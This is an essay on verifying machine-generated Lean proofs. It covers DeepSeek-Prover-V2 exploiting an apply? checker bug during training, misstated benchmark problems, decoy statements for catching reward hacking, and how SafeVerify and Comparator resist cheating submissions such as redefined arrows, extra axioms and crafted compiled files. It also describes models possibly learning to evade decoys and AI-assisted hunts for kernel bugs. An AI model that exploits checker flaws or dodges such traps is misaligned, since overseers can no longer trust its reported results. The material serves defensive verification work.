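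A lone success on a hard problem therefore changes the model most. This is how a model learns difficult techniques and also how it learns to exploit flaws in the checker. If the model cannot solve a problem legitimately, an attempt that happens to exploit a flaw will be the only one to score 1. The same flaw may also work on every other problem, whereas most legitimate techniques help with only a few.

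Choosing the training problems carefully may not help. DeepSeek's paper describes choosing problems that were challenging but solvable for the model. If this selection relies on the same flawed checker, problems that the model "solved" only through the flaw stay in the training set.

### One attempt in a million

With a flaw that one attempt in a million meets by chance, a million independent attempts find it with a probability of about 63 percent, as the first section calculated. For ten million attempts the probability is

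1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from one model with fixed tendencies. Suppose that half of all models would hit the flaw an average of twice in a million attempts and the other half never would. The average rate across models is still one in a million, but ten million attempts by one model have only about a one-half chance of finding the flaw. A model that never writes the command containing the flaw won't find it, however many attempts it makes.

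After the first hit, the dependence works the other way, because training makes the model more likely to use the flaw again. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt uses the flaw. Twenty rounds would multiply the odds by 1,048,576, from one in a million to about even. Real training is less regular, and the model can stop using a flaw if the training program doesn't sample it for a while. The independent-attempts formula gives only the chance of at least one hit, not how often the model uses the flaw afterwards.

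### A search command that reported success

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to the company's description, quoted by InfoQ (2025), DeepSeek made some of the training data by dividing problems into steps. When the smaller model could not prove a problem in one go but could prove all of its steps, DeepSeek joined those proofs into a complete one. The company claimed to have solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition, and 88.9 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems.

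On 30 April, Jiang (2025) opened a discussion of the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* results on the Lean community's forum. The first replies were admiring, but the next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the 7-billion-parameter model, pointed out that both PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix relied on `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a way to finish a step. Apart from that command, the proofs seemed to prove nothing of substance. Rute noticed that one of them ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Other users ran the proofs through their own tools, which reported them as incomplete, and Pietro Monticone found another `apply?` in one of the miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published.

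When `apply?` finds no way to finish a step, it lists suggestions and leaves a placeholder for the missing proof so that a human user can keep working. Lean normally warns that the theorem is unfinished. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced why the warning had not appeared. In the affected versions, `apply?` left a special placeholder that Lean uses where it has already reported an error. Lean hides later error messages that mention this placeholder, since they usually result from the first error, but `apply?` had not reported one. If the proof also contained a certain unrelated mistake, Lean stopped at that mistake, hid the message about it, and never reached the step that sends the theorem to the kernel.

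The resulting file produced no errors and no warning about a missing proof, but it contained no theorem. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classed this as a bad user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because a later proof could not cite the theorem. The kernel had not accepted anything false. DeepSeek's program had counted the proof as accepted because Lean reported no errors or warnings. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that version's checking relied on warning messages and the new version probably used the same code.

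DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9, which was almost a year old. The form of the bug that its model encountered had already disappeared in version 4.13 because of a change in the order of Lean's checks. Zhu found a related form that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it in 4.20.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the usual checks to see which would have caught the faulty proofs in Lean 4.9:

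| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Build the file | Passes |
| Replay the compiled file with lean4checker | Passes, because it contains no theorem to check |
| List the theorem's axioms | Fails, because Lean does not know the theorem |
| Compare the submission with the judge's statement | Fails, because the theorem is missing |

The second row is the surprising one, since Rute calls lean4checker the gold standard in general. lean4checker would have correctly found no errors, because everything in the compiled file was valid. In terms of the acceptance criterion, the certificate c was missing, and nobody had checked that it existed.

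Listing the axioms would have worked in Lean 4.9, but not in every version. While investigating, Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19, where the command that lists axioms could report none for a theorem the kernel had never accepted. That version did show an error during the build, so requiring both a clean build and only permitted axioms would have been safe in both versions.

### How much was wrong, and whether the model meant it

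At least three claimed proofs depended on the fault, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. GasStationManager ran all 439 published miniF2F solutions through SafeVerify, a tool that compares each submission with a reference statement, and found only one bad proof. It was in the half of miniF2F that developers use for tuning, so the score of 88.9 percent on the test half did not change. DeepSeek had not published its PutnamBench proofs. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, suspected they were "nonsense", according to InfoQ, but on 6 May Rute still expected the verified number to be close to 49.

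Zhu first thought the model had exploited the fault by coincidence. He changed his mind a day later because the two PutnamBench proofs both used a function on infinite cardinal numbers that was irrelevant to the problems, and this function caused the unrelated mistake needed to trigger the fault. DeepSeek's paper had described the function as a trick that only the smaller model used. Zhu thought the skill the model had discovered was exploiting a bug. Xin added that he had never seen `apply?` in the previous version's proofs.

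This is good evidence that training rewarded the combination, but it doesn't show that the model knew the proofs were invalid. The model only needed to learn that attempts using the combination tended to succeed. Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that `apply?` may have looked like a legitimate step in it. He had also wondered why the model didn't use the trick everywhere, since it would have "solved" any problem. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained it for long enough.

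The miniF2F proof looks more like an accident. The missing step was meant to state that the average of m numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. The model wrote the root as a power with exponent 1/m, but as Zhu observed in GasStationManager's discussion, Lean would treat this as whole-number division, which gives 0 for every m above 1. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so for the numbers ½ and ½ the step becomes ½ ≥ 1, which no valid proof could establish. The model probably made a common mistake about division, and the fault let the proof through anyway.

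### Misstated problems pay just as well

The acceptance criterion doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people had in mind, so a correct proof of a misstated theorem scores 1. An incorrect proof that gets past a flawed checker also scores 1, and training reinforces both in the same way.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word, and it is smaller than N. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and as the first section showed, anything follows from a contradiction. A model found a proof that uses this contradiction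 and none of the combinatorics, and the kernel correctly accepted it. Considering only periods greater than 0 removes the contradiction.

Misstatements can also make a true problem false. A problem in FormalMath, a larger benchmark, asks how two sets are related. The set M contains a² + 1, and N contains b² − 4b + 5, for all positive whole numbers a and b. The expected answer is that M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, however, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 4 is 0. N should begin 1, 2, 5, 10, but the formal version begins 5, 10, 17. It lacks 2, which is in M, so the formal statement is false.

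A false problem can do harm in training if the checker has a flaw. Honest attempts at the problem earn nothing, so an attempt can score only by using the flaw, and any that does gets the large adjustment for a lone success.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such defects in five Lean benchmarks (13 variants, 10,318 problems in total). They wrote metaprograms that look for risky patterns in a statement. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, so when a statement divides by b, one program has Lean try to prove that b is not 0, and reports the division if Lean can't. Other programs search for numbers that refute the statement, or try to derive a contradiction from its assumptions.

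The search produced 4,833 findings, and Lean confirmed a defect in 398 of them. Many of the others are warnings about statements that may be fine, and the same defect can be counted several times because miniF2F alone appears in seven variants, so neither number is an error rate. ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its prover, accounts for 208 of the 398. Its files declare an axiom or leave out a proof in 199 places. An axiom in a problem file is also a loophole, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything.

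These programs can't check whether a statement expresses the original problem, so the researchers also tested language models on 92 problems whose errors were already known. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. Such a model can reduce the reading people have to do but can't replace it.

Defects in a benchmark's statements distort scores in both directions. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover and Kimina-Prover both scored 0 on 20 provably defective problems, since the statements were unprovable. After the statements were corrected, DeepSeek's model solved three and Kimina-Prover two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores. If a benchmark contains both kinds of defect, its total score may look reasonable by luck.

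For evaluation itself, the paper describes four kinds of loophole without estimating how common they are:

- the `apply?` fault
- the shortcut that accepts the result of a compiled program without a kernel check
- axioms in the problem files or in anything they import
- tactics so powerful that they finish a badly stated problem by brute calculation

Trained provers use the shortcut. GasStationManager found it in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions. One he examined more closely only counted the elements of a small set, so its result was probably right.

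Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders declare problems with a command that doesn't make the unproved statement available for later use, ban axioms from problem files, and record which version of Lean each benchmark is for. They also recommend turning off a feature that treats undeclared names as new variables, because it lets a typo change a statement unnoticed. For evaluation, they recommend using up-to-date Lean versions, checking the axioms, and using the strictest available verification when computing the reward. They say Comparator would not address the `apply?` fault, which is hard to reconcile with Comparator's published guarantee, because a missing theorem cannot match the judge's statement.

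A benchmark announced in February 2026 shows why builders need both kinds of advice. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, collected 297 formal statements of unsolved problems. His checks were a clean build, a list of 19 forbidden words and a list of axioms. Lean users told him that these would miss a submission that changed the meaning of the statement, and recommended Comparator. But a stricter checker would still have accepted the benchmark's only success so far, a proof by Gemini 3 Flash. The statement it proved was a simple bound already known in the literature, which somebody had labelled as open by mistake.

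Such proofs can at least reveal the misstatement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

### Decoys, negations and stricter rewards

GasStationManager's main worry was that training rewards a model for breaking the checker without alerting anyone. He proposed adding "canaries", statements known to be false, to the training problems. No valid proof of a canary exists, so if the checker accepts one, the checker must have a flaw. Canaries would have easily caught the `apply?` fault, because it also worked on the statement False.

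Decoys expose a flaw sooner if the model attempts them in the same way as other problems. Suppose that 1 percent of the problems are decoys and that the model uses a flaw equally often on all of them. The probability that at least one of 300 uses is on a decoy is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the model uses the flaw only a hundredth as often on decoys, the probability drops to about 3 percent. Rute replied that a language model may not seriously try to prove something obviously false. The decoys therefore have to look plausible.

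GasStationManager's other version trains a prover on both a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts proofs of both, at least one proof is wrong. Nobody needs to know which, so this also works for open conjectures, where the false statement may look as plausible as the true one. The drawback is that half the problems in these pairs have no valid proof.

With a small change, the pairs can also expose some misstatements. Let H be a problem's assumptions and C its conclusion. The judge asks for proofs of H → C and H → ¬C. If the checker is sound, both can have proofs only if H contradicts itself, as in the problem about periodic words. Using the negation ¬(H → C) instead would not reveal the contradiction, because a contradictory H makes H → C true, so its negation has no proof.

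GasStationManager himself raised the main objection to decoys. If developers discard every model that proves a decoy, they may be left with models that have "evolved" to avoid the traps, though he did not know whether this would happen in practice. Suppose that 10 of 100 trained models use a flaw, and one of these uses it only on problems that don't look like decoys. Discarding the other nine is a large improvement, but the 91 models left include one bad model that the decoys can't detect. Training further copies of the survivors under the same test would favour that model's behaviour, as would penalising models for proving decoys.

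The objection is much weaker if developers use the alarm to find and fix the flaw, then go back to a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared. Once the flaw is gone, a model gains nothing by avoiding decoys. However, going back wastes some training, and developers may not know when the flaw first earned a reward. It is also safer to keep some decoys out of training and use them only for testing.

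GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read the accepted proofs. He gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Neither had access to Lean, but both identified the `apply?` line. However, both also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 positive whole numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. Because models make errors like this, they are more useful for selecting proofs to inspect than for deciding the reward.

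Decoys only show that a flaw exists, so GasStationManager and Rute both wanted better checking. In reply to Rute's list, GasStationManager advised every laboratory to put the safest possible checker inside the training loop, even if it is slower, because a flaw is harder to deal with once the model has learned it. As a compromise, Rute proposed using a fast checker in the loop and running a more rigorous one periodically and on all final results. The model can then keep earning rewards from a flaw in the fast checker until the next rigorous run. If the odds of the model using the flaw double each round, a rigorous run every five rounds limits the growth to a factor of 32, provided the developers then remove what the model has learned.

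They disagreed about how many flaws to expect. GasStationManager thought designers should assume the checker will sometimes have bugs. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* supports this view with figures from another proof assistant, Agda, which had 9 open and 74 closed reports about proofs of False. Rute replied that a small, heavily inspected checker would leave little to attack, and that most of what DeepSeek had needed already existed. He thought lean4checker lacked only a check of the axioms and a comparison of the theorems with the original statements.

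## Lean, 2025 and 2026: separating the statement, the build and the check

On 7 May 2025, a week after Lean users began picking apart DeepSeek's proofs, Rute asked Lean's developers for an official way to check a proof from an untrusted author. Volunteers had already written two tools for the job, SafeVerify by GasStationManager and an autograder by Rob Lewis. But neither had official support, and they might depend on parts of Lean whose bugs nobody treated as urgent. Rute wanted a program that would:

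- check finished proofs in a trusted kernel
- find out which axioms each theorem uses by going through its proof, without relying on Lean's command for listing axioms
- compare each theorem with a reference copy from the judge
- follow a public specification, so that other people could write their own versions or prove one correct
- have the developers' official support, with any false acceptance treated like a kernel bug

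The second item was easier than he feared. He knew of two bugs that had made the axiom command produce misleading output, but lean4checker would have rejected the proof in both cases. Mario Carneiro replied that, as far as he understood it, the command's code is correct as long as the kernel built the records that the code searches. A judge can therefore replay the proof and then list the axioms, as SafeVerify did.

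Carneiro was less happy about the third item, because Lean handles two sets of definitions poorly when neither extends the other. He suggested that the judge define a proposition, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and that the author prove a theorem in a file that builds on this definition. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel can check directly whether the author's theorem has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, without a comparison program. Rute objected that benchmarks and homework are seldom written this way, and that the approach gets awkward when the author has to supply a definition as well as a proof. The tools now in use compare two files.

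### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference arranges the available checks in order of strength:

| Check | What it stops | What the user still trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor | Gaps in this proof, bugs in honest tactics | The imported libraries, including their axioms |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Gaps in earlier results it relies on, added axioms | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
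| Replaying the stored proofs with lean4checker | Theorems that a metaprogram or a bug in Lean added without a kernel check | That no author has attacked the machine or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator with a second kernel | Deliberate deception, including attacks during the build, and bugs in only one of the kernels | The challenge statement and the sandbox |

The ticks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof that may rely on anything the file and its imports declare. If an earlier lemma has no proof, a theorem that cites it still gets the ticks. Lean records each missing proof as a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`, so the second check finds the gap.

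According to the manual, a build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the ticks. That was not true in Lean 4.9, where the `apply?` fault could produce a clean build with no theorem in it. A build also checks only the files included in it, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce a proof, asks whether the build compiles the file with the main theorem.

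In its strictest mode, lean4checker replays a project's own compiled files and everything the project imports. According to *Deprecated*, a notice on Lean's package index, Reservoir, the tool now comes with Lean as leanchecker and is not an external verifier because it uses Lean's own kernel. The manual recommends running it routinely, partly to deter simple attacks. But a determined attacker's code may already have run on the machine during the build, in which case later checks on that machine provide little assurance.

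The fourth level has changed since the Lean 4.29 edition of the Lean Language Reference. In that edition, Comparator used only the official kernel, so the whole procedure relied on that kernel being correct. The current edition also recommends turning on a second kernel.

### SafeVerify

SafeVerify compares two compiled files. One is the target, which the judge compiles and which contains the statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. The other is the submission. According to the tool's own description, Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays both files through the kernel and compares only the replayed copies, so it doesn't matter what a metaprogram did to Lean's records. Everything declared in the target must appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the judge left the body open for the author to fill in. The submission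 may depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A missing theorem is simply an error here, which is why SafeVerify caught the faulty DeepSeek proof that lean4checker would have passed over.

SafeVerify's rule for open definitions allows more changes than it appears to. Suppose the judge asks the author to write a function f and defines g(n) as f(n) + 1. Because g depends on the unfinished f, SafeVerify treats g as unfinished too and lets the author replace its body with 0. The judge can prevent this by making g take a function as an argument, so that its definition is complete without f.

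Rute asked Carneiro for an example that would break SafeVerify, and Carneiro found another gap. SafeVerify replays the submitted file but not the files it imports, so an author who can supply an import can put anything in it without it being checked. GasStationManager's own website accepts only single files, which can import only the judge's fixed libraries. For larger submissions, GasStationManager proposed replaying all imports except those on a list of trusted libraries. SafeVerify also leaves compilation to the judge, who has to compile the submission in a sandbox.

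### How Comparator works

Lean's developers created Comparator's repository on 6 June 2025, a month after Rute's proposal, and an early version of Lean's README warned that nobody independent had tested it. They built it for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked how it would work, and its developer, Henrik Böving, explained that it takes the challenge file to be trustworthy and the submission to be "arbitrarily evil". In the current version, described in Lean's README, the steps are:

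1. Build the judge's challenge and write it to an export file.
2. Build the submission in a sandbox.
3. Write the submission to an export file, in a separate process that also runs in a sandbox.
4. Read both export files and compare the statements, along with every definition on which they depend.
5. Check that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. Replay the submission in Lean's kernel and, if the judge wishes, in nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

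The sandbox, a program called landrun, lets code in the submission read the judge's files but write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. The build folder also contains the compiled challenge, but Comparator exports the challenge before the author's code runs, so changing the compiled copy doesn't help a dishonest author. Changing the compiled library doesn't help either, because Comparator rechecks the library results that the proof uses.

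Step 3 uses a separate exporter so that the program that reports the verdict never loads the compiled submission. A compiled Lean file is little more than a piece of computer memory saved to disk. Lean maps it back into its own memory and follows the addresses in it without checking where they lead, so a file with carefully chosen wrong addresses might take control of the program that reads it. If that program also reported the verdict, the attacker could make it report an acceptance. An attacker who takes control of the exporter can only send text to Comparator, and that text still has to pass steps 4 to 6. The exporter is in much the same position as DRAT-trim, the unverified program that supplies hints to a verified SAT checker.

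To add two large numbers, the kernel recognises addition by name and uses fast built-in arithmetic instead of working through the definition. If an export file defined addition differently, the kernel could derive one answer from the definition and another from the built-in arithmetic, and so prove a contradiction. *Future work and open issues*, another chapter of the book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, calls it an open question how a checker can rule this out without trusting the exporter. In October 2025, Comparator compared such definitions only if the challenge used them. Böving considered an attack by this route unlikely. Comparator now always compares all definitions that have a special meaning for the kernel with those in the judge's own export.

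Comparator runs Lean's kernel inside its own process. The README argues that this is safe because the worst outcome is that the kernel wrongly accepts a proof, and a submission that could cause this could also do so if the kernel ran in a separate process. This argument is weaker when a second kernel, nanoda, is also supposed to be able to reject the proof. A submission that used a memory error in Lean's kernel to take over Comparator's process could make it ignore nanoda's result.

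### One challenge, three submissions

In December 2025 Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, asked other users about their experience with it, and Böving posted a small complete example there. The challenge is modus ponens, the rule of the example logic, stated as a theorem:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

The judge also writes a configuration file, shown here with the second kernel switched on:

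```
{
  "theorem_names": ["mp"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "enable_nanoda": true,
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

The challenge file contains the acceptance criterion's s, the last line of the configuration is its X, and the author supplies only `Solution.lean`. Three versions of that file follow.

The first, Böving's, repeats the statement and gives the proof `fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp`. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function, so `hpq` turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying it to `hp`, a proof of P, gives the proof of Q that the theorem requires.

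The second file starts with a metaprogram that makes Lean read every formula with an arrow as the proposition True. The next line copies the judge's statement exactly, but Lean now stores it as "for all P and Q, True", which has a one-word proof.

The third declares an axiom named `shortcut` that has the same statement as `mp`, then proves `mp` by citing it.

| Step | Honest proof | Redefined arrow | Extra axiom |
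| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build and export | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Compare statements | Same | Different: refused | Same |
| Check axioms | None used | | `shortcut` not on the list: refused |
| Replay in the kernels | Accepted | | |

The kernel would have accepted all three, because each file contains a valid proof of some statement from some set of axioms. A submission with no theorem called `mp` would fail when Comparator compares the statements, and one that leaves the proof as `sorry` would fail the axiom check.

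Comparator compares statements as trees, symbol by symbol, so it sometimes rejects a legitimate proof because two different trees have the same meaning. Thomas Zhu reported in the same discussion that even a more permissive comparison does this occasionally. His team at Seed-Prover tested whether the kernel accepts the two statements as equal by definition. This test failed in a few cases because a standard line at the top of the file had changed how Lean translated the statement, and someone had to confirm by hand that the proof was legitimate.

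### Blanks for the author to fill in

Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, and the judge can't put the answer in the challenge without revealing it. Comparator at first rejected all such submissions because the author's definition differed from the judge's placeholder. Now the judge can list definitions as holes for the author to fill in. In the README's example, the author must define a number `large` and prove that 37 < `large`, for example by setting `large` to 38.

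An author can use a hole to pass every check without answering the question. Suppose the judge wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The judge leaves a proposition A open in the challenge, expecting it to be True or False, and asks for a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if A does. But the author can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to Lean's README, a further verifier, possibly a person, must always inspect the contents of the holes. When there are only two possible answers, the judge can avoid the problem by writing both the statement and its negation in advance and accepting a proof of either.

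### Three permitted axioms, and the compiler as a fourth

Lean's standard axioms are general principles of mathematics:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between a and b, they become equal when one treats related objects as the same. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, builds the real numbers in this way from sequences of fractions.
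- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, one can pick an element.

The three axioms together imply the excluded middle. A judge who refused them would have to reject most proofs that use Mathlib. Permitting them carries little risk, because they are the same for every submission and a 2019 proof on paper shows that Lean's logic, including all three, is consistent if a somewhat strengthened form of ordinary set theory is. Comparator's list of permitted axioms can also include others, for instance when a problem is meant to assume an unproved conjecture. Listing an axiom by name is useful only if the name refers to the right statement. A log in Rute's discussion shows Comparator exporting the three axioms from the challenge along with the theorem, so it has the judge's own version of each.

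Proofs by native evaluation need a different approach. They use the shortcut from the first section, in which compiled code does a long calculation and Lean adds the result as an axiom. For example, the Lean tactic `bv_decide` runs a compiled checker on a certificate from a SAT solver.

This is sound only if the compiled code always gives the answer that the definitions imply. Suppose the definition of f gives f(3) = 7, but a library replaces f with a faster program that returns 8. The kernel can prove f(3) = 7 and native evaluation supplies f(3) = 8, so 7 = 8 follows. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Niels Voss estimated that Lean has hundreds of such replacements, thought it very unlikely that all were correct, and noted that Lean doesn't track them as it tracks axioms. He also recalled a bug in which the C compiler that translates Lean's output removed an infinite loop.

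Up to version 4.28, according to the Lean Language Reference, all of these proofs used one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Anyone who permitted it for one harmless calculation also permitted every other result of compiled code, including wrong ones. Since version 4.29, the standard tactics add a separate axiom for each calculation, asserting only that calculation's result. Readers can therefore see what a proof takes on trust, and perhaps confirm it by other means. But the new axioms are not on the usual list of permitted axioms, so Comparator still rejects the proof, and a checker without the Lean compiler cannot repeat the calculation. Authors can sometimes replace native evaluation with an explicit proof, and SafeVerify's README links to a tool that does this.

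### Twenty seconds per proof

Chris Bailey had replied to Rute's proposal by saying that one tool was unlikely to suit everyone, because replaying a whole library takes too long in a training loop or on a website that grades exercises. Böving's measurements support this. Comparator took about 20 seconds to check a solution to an Erdős problem on one core of a fast desktop processor, with a compiled copy of Mathlib already in place. Most of that time went into building, exporting and reading the files. The code that compares statements and axioms is only 176 lines long.

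For a prize or a published result, a 20-second check is negligible. In training, where a model might make 32 attempts at each problem, checking all of them would take nearly 11 minutes of processor time per problem. Only attempts that build successfully need the check, so the actual time is lower. Still, as Jannis Limperg pointed out, the expensive chips that run the model sit idle until the checks finish.

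Böving knew that Comparator would run faster if it treated the theorems of a trusted library as permitted axioms and skipped their proofs. He did not want this in the official tool, because "it passed Comparator" would then no longer have a single meaning. Limperg thought that clear documentation and a secure default would be enough. Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it would not damage the reputation of the full one. Other tools now offer faster checking. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a service built to check large numbers of proofs. It warns that the service relies on Lean's environment behaving correctly, and refers users with untrusted code to slower, isolated checkers.

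At the end of 2025 few people seem to have used Comparator. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems with AI, checked his proofs by hand or with a script that he called "definitely easily exploitable". Comparator's condition that the judge must never have compiled the submission before put him off, because he often worked on parts of a proof for a long time and had probably compiled them already. Rute answered that an author can compile as much as they like, as long as the challenge is kept somewhere safe and the final check runs on a clean machine. Another user spent most of a day finding versions of Lean, the exporter and Comparator that worked together. The developers then began publishing matching versions, and Reservoir lists Comparator 0.1.0, for Lean 4.35, in October 2026.

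### Two judges on 492 conjectures

The best public comparison of SafeVerify and Comparator comes from *OEIS Open*, the August 2026 benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. A model could spend up to $50 on each conjecture and had to prove either the conjecture or its negation. The models had full access to a command line, so Adamczewski assumed that they might tamper with Lean, its library or the statement. He divided each attempt among three containers without network access:

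1. The model works in the first. Only the text of its proof leaves it.
2. The second holds a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof.
3. The third receives the compiled file, compiles its own copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the pair.

His second run of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions, through Comparator, implies these counts:

| | Comparator accepts | Comparator does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
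| SafeVerify accepts | 142 | 5 |
| SafeVerify does not | 2 | 343 |

The 343 include conjectures for which the model never submitted a proof, so the other three numbers are more informative. At least one tool accepted 149 solutions, and both accepted 142 of them. SafeVerify ran out of resources on the two that only Comparator accepted. The other five are for the conjectures with defective Lean statements, so those disagreements began with the judge's files. With Comparator's verdicts, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 29 percent, still ahead of GPT-5.5 at 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 22 percent.

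This is good evidence that either tool is adequate for ordinary submissions, but much weaker evidence about hostile ones, because the model's submissions were presumably attempts to prove the conjectures, not to deceive the checker. SafeVerify also relies on Lean's official kernel, as Comparator does unless the judge turns on nanoda, so both could wrongly accept the same proof if it exploits a flaw in that kernel.

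The container design suggests one case where the tools would differ. The author's code runs in the second container, where it could produce a compiled file with false addresses. The third container loads this file in the same program that gives the verdict. Comparator uses a separate exporter to avoid this. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions of the benchmark.

### What is left to trust

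For a judge who does everything the manual recommends, the Lean Language Reference lists five remaining assumptions:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No single bug affects all the kernels in use.
- The challenge statement contains no human error and nothing misleading.

Lean's logic is the least worrying assumption. The second and third concern ordinary software, which needs updates. According to Comparator's README, judges should start it with an extra system restriction, because landrun has a weakness that only a later version of Linux will remove. One evaluation project on Reservoir installs landrun, the exporter and Comparator at fixed revisions, because landrun's numbered releases up to 0.1.15 lacked fixes that Comparator needs. A judge who doesn't want to rely on landrun can build the submission on another machine and copy over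 only the compiled files.

No program can remove the assumption about the challenge statement. Rute expected that many challenges would contain mistakes, and that many proofs would arrive without a challenge because nobody had written one before the author started. He suggested automatically extracting the statement and its definitions from the submission and reading only those. Böving thought this could easily go wrong, since the file that everything depends on would come from the untrusted side. Rute also made a safer suggestion, which was to have someone restate the theorem independently and require the author's result to prove the new version. If a reader still doubts what a statement means, the manual recommends looking closely at its notation and definitions, and mentions that some external checkers can print it in a raw form unaffected by the author's notation.

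The 4.29 edition assumed that the official kernel was correct, whereas now the assumption is only that the kernels in use do not all fail on the same proof. The difference soon mattered. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), some of the kernel flaws that the developers fixed that summer could get a false theorem past Comparator unless a second checker was running.

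## 2026: AI-assisted searches for flaws in kernels

A proof of False that the checker accepts is enough to demonstrate a soundness bug. Searching for these bugs therefore suits language models, which can write a file, run the checker and get an immediate result, as they do when trying to prove a theorem. In 2026 several people used models this way, and from July to September Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs, most of them in the kernel.

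### Ten contradictions in March

Tristan Stérin first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on honest proofs. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) reports that he and Yannick Forster gave the model a prompt and then let it work without further input. One task was to reprove the 260 lemmas of an existing Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. The model proved 258 of them, and 70 percent of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

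In March he reused this set-up with a different goal. The model now had to prove a contradiction, and it had hints from experts to help it. It succeeded ten times:

| Checker | Proofs of a contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean, official kernel | 0 |
| Lean, nanoda | 2 |
| Lean, lean4lean | 1 |

Stérin warned that the hints for Rocq were better, so the counts do not show which system has fewer flaws. Suppose two kernels have ten flaws each, and a model finds 70 percent of the flaws with good hints but only 10 percent with poor ones. It would find seven flaws in the kernel with good hints and one in the other.

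The ten successes are solid evidence, since anyone can rerun a proof of a contradiction. The zero for Lean's official kernel is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one model, with one set of hints, did not find a flaw. People found flaws in that kernel over the following months, and some of them were presumably already present in March.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

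On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of nanoda about a week out of date accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a repair ready one hour later. Joachim Breitner, one of the developers, reviewed the repair and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. This chronology comes from a postmortem by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

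The flaw was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. An inductive type is nested if its own elements appear inside another type, as in a tree where each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle the tree, the kernel makes a copy of the list type that holds only trees and treats the two types as a pair.

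Some types take parameters that their elements never use. For example, a type "labelled list" might take two parameters, the type of its items and a number that serves as a label, but its lists would store only the items. When the kernel writes out its special copy, it drops the label. The kernel then checked the copy, so it did not detect a label that was not a number, or was not a meaningful expression at all. The repair makes the kernel check the types of all such arguments before dropping them.

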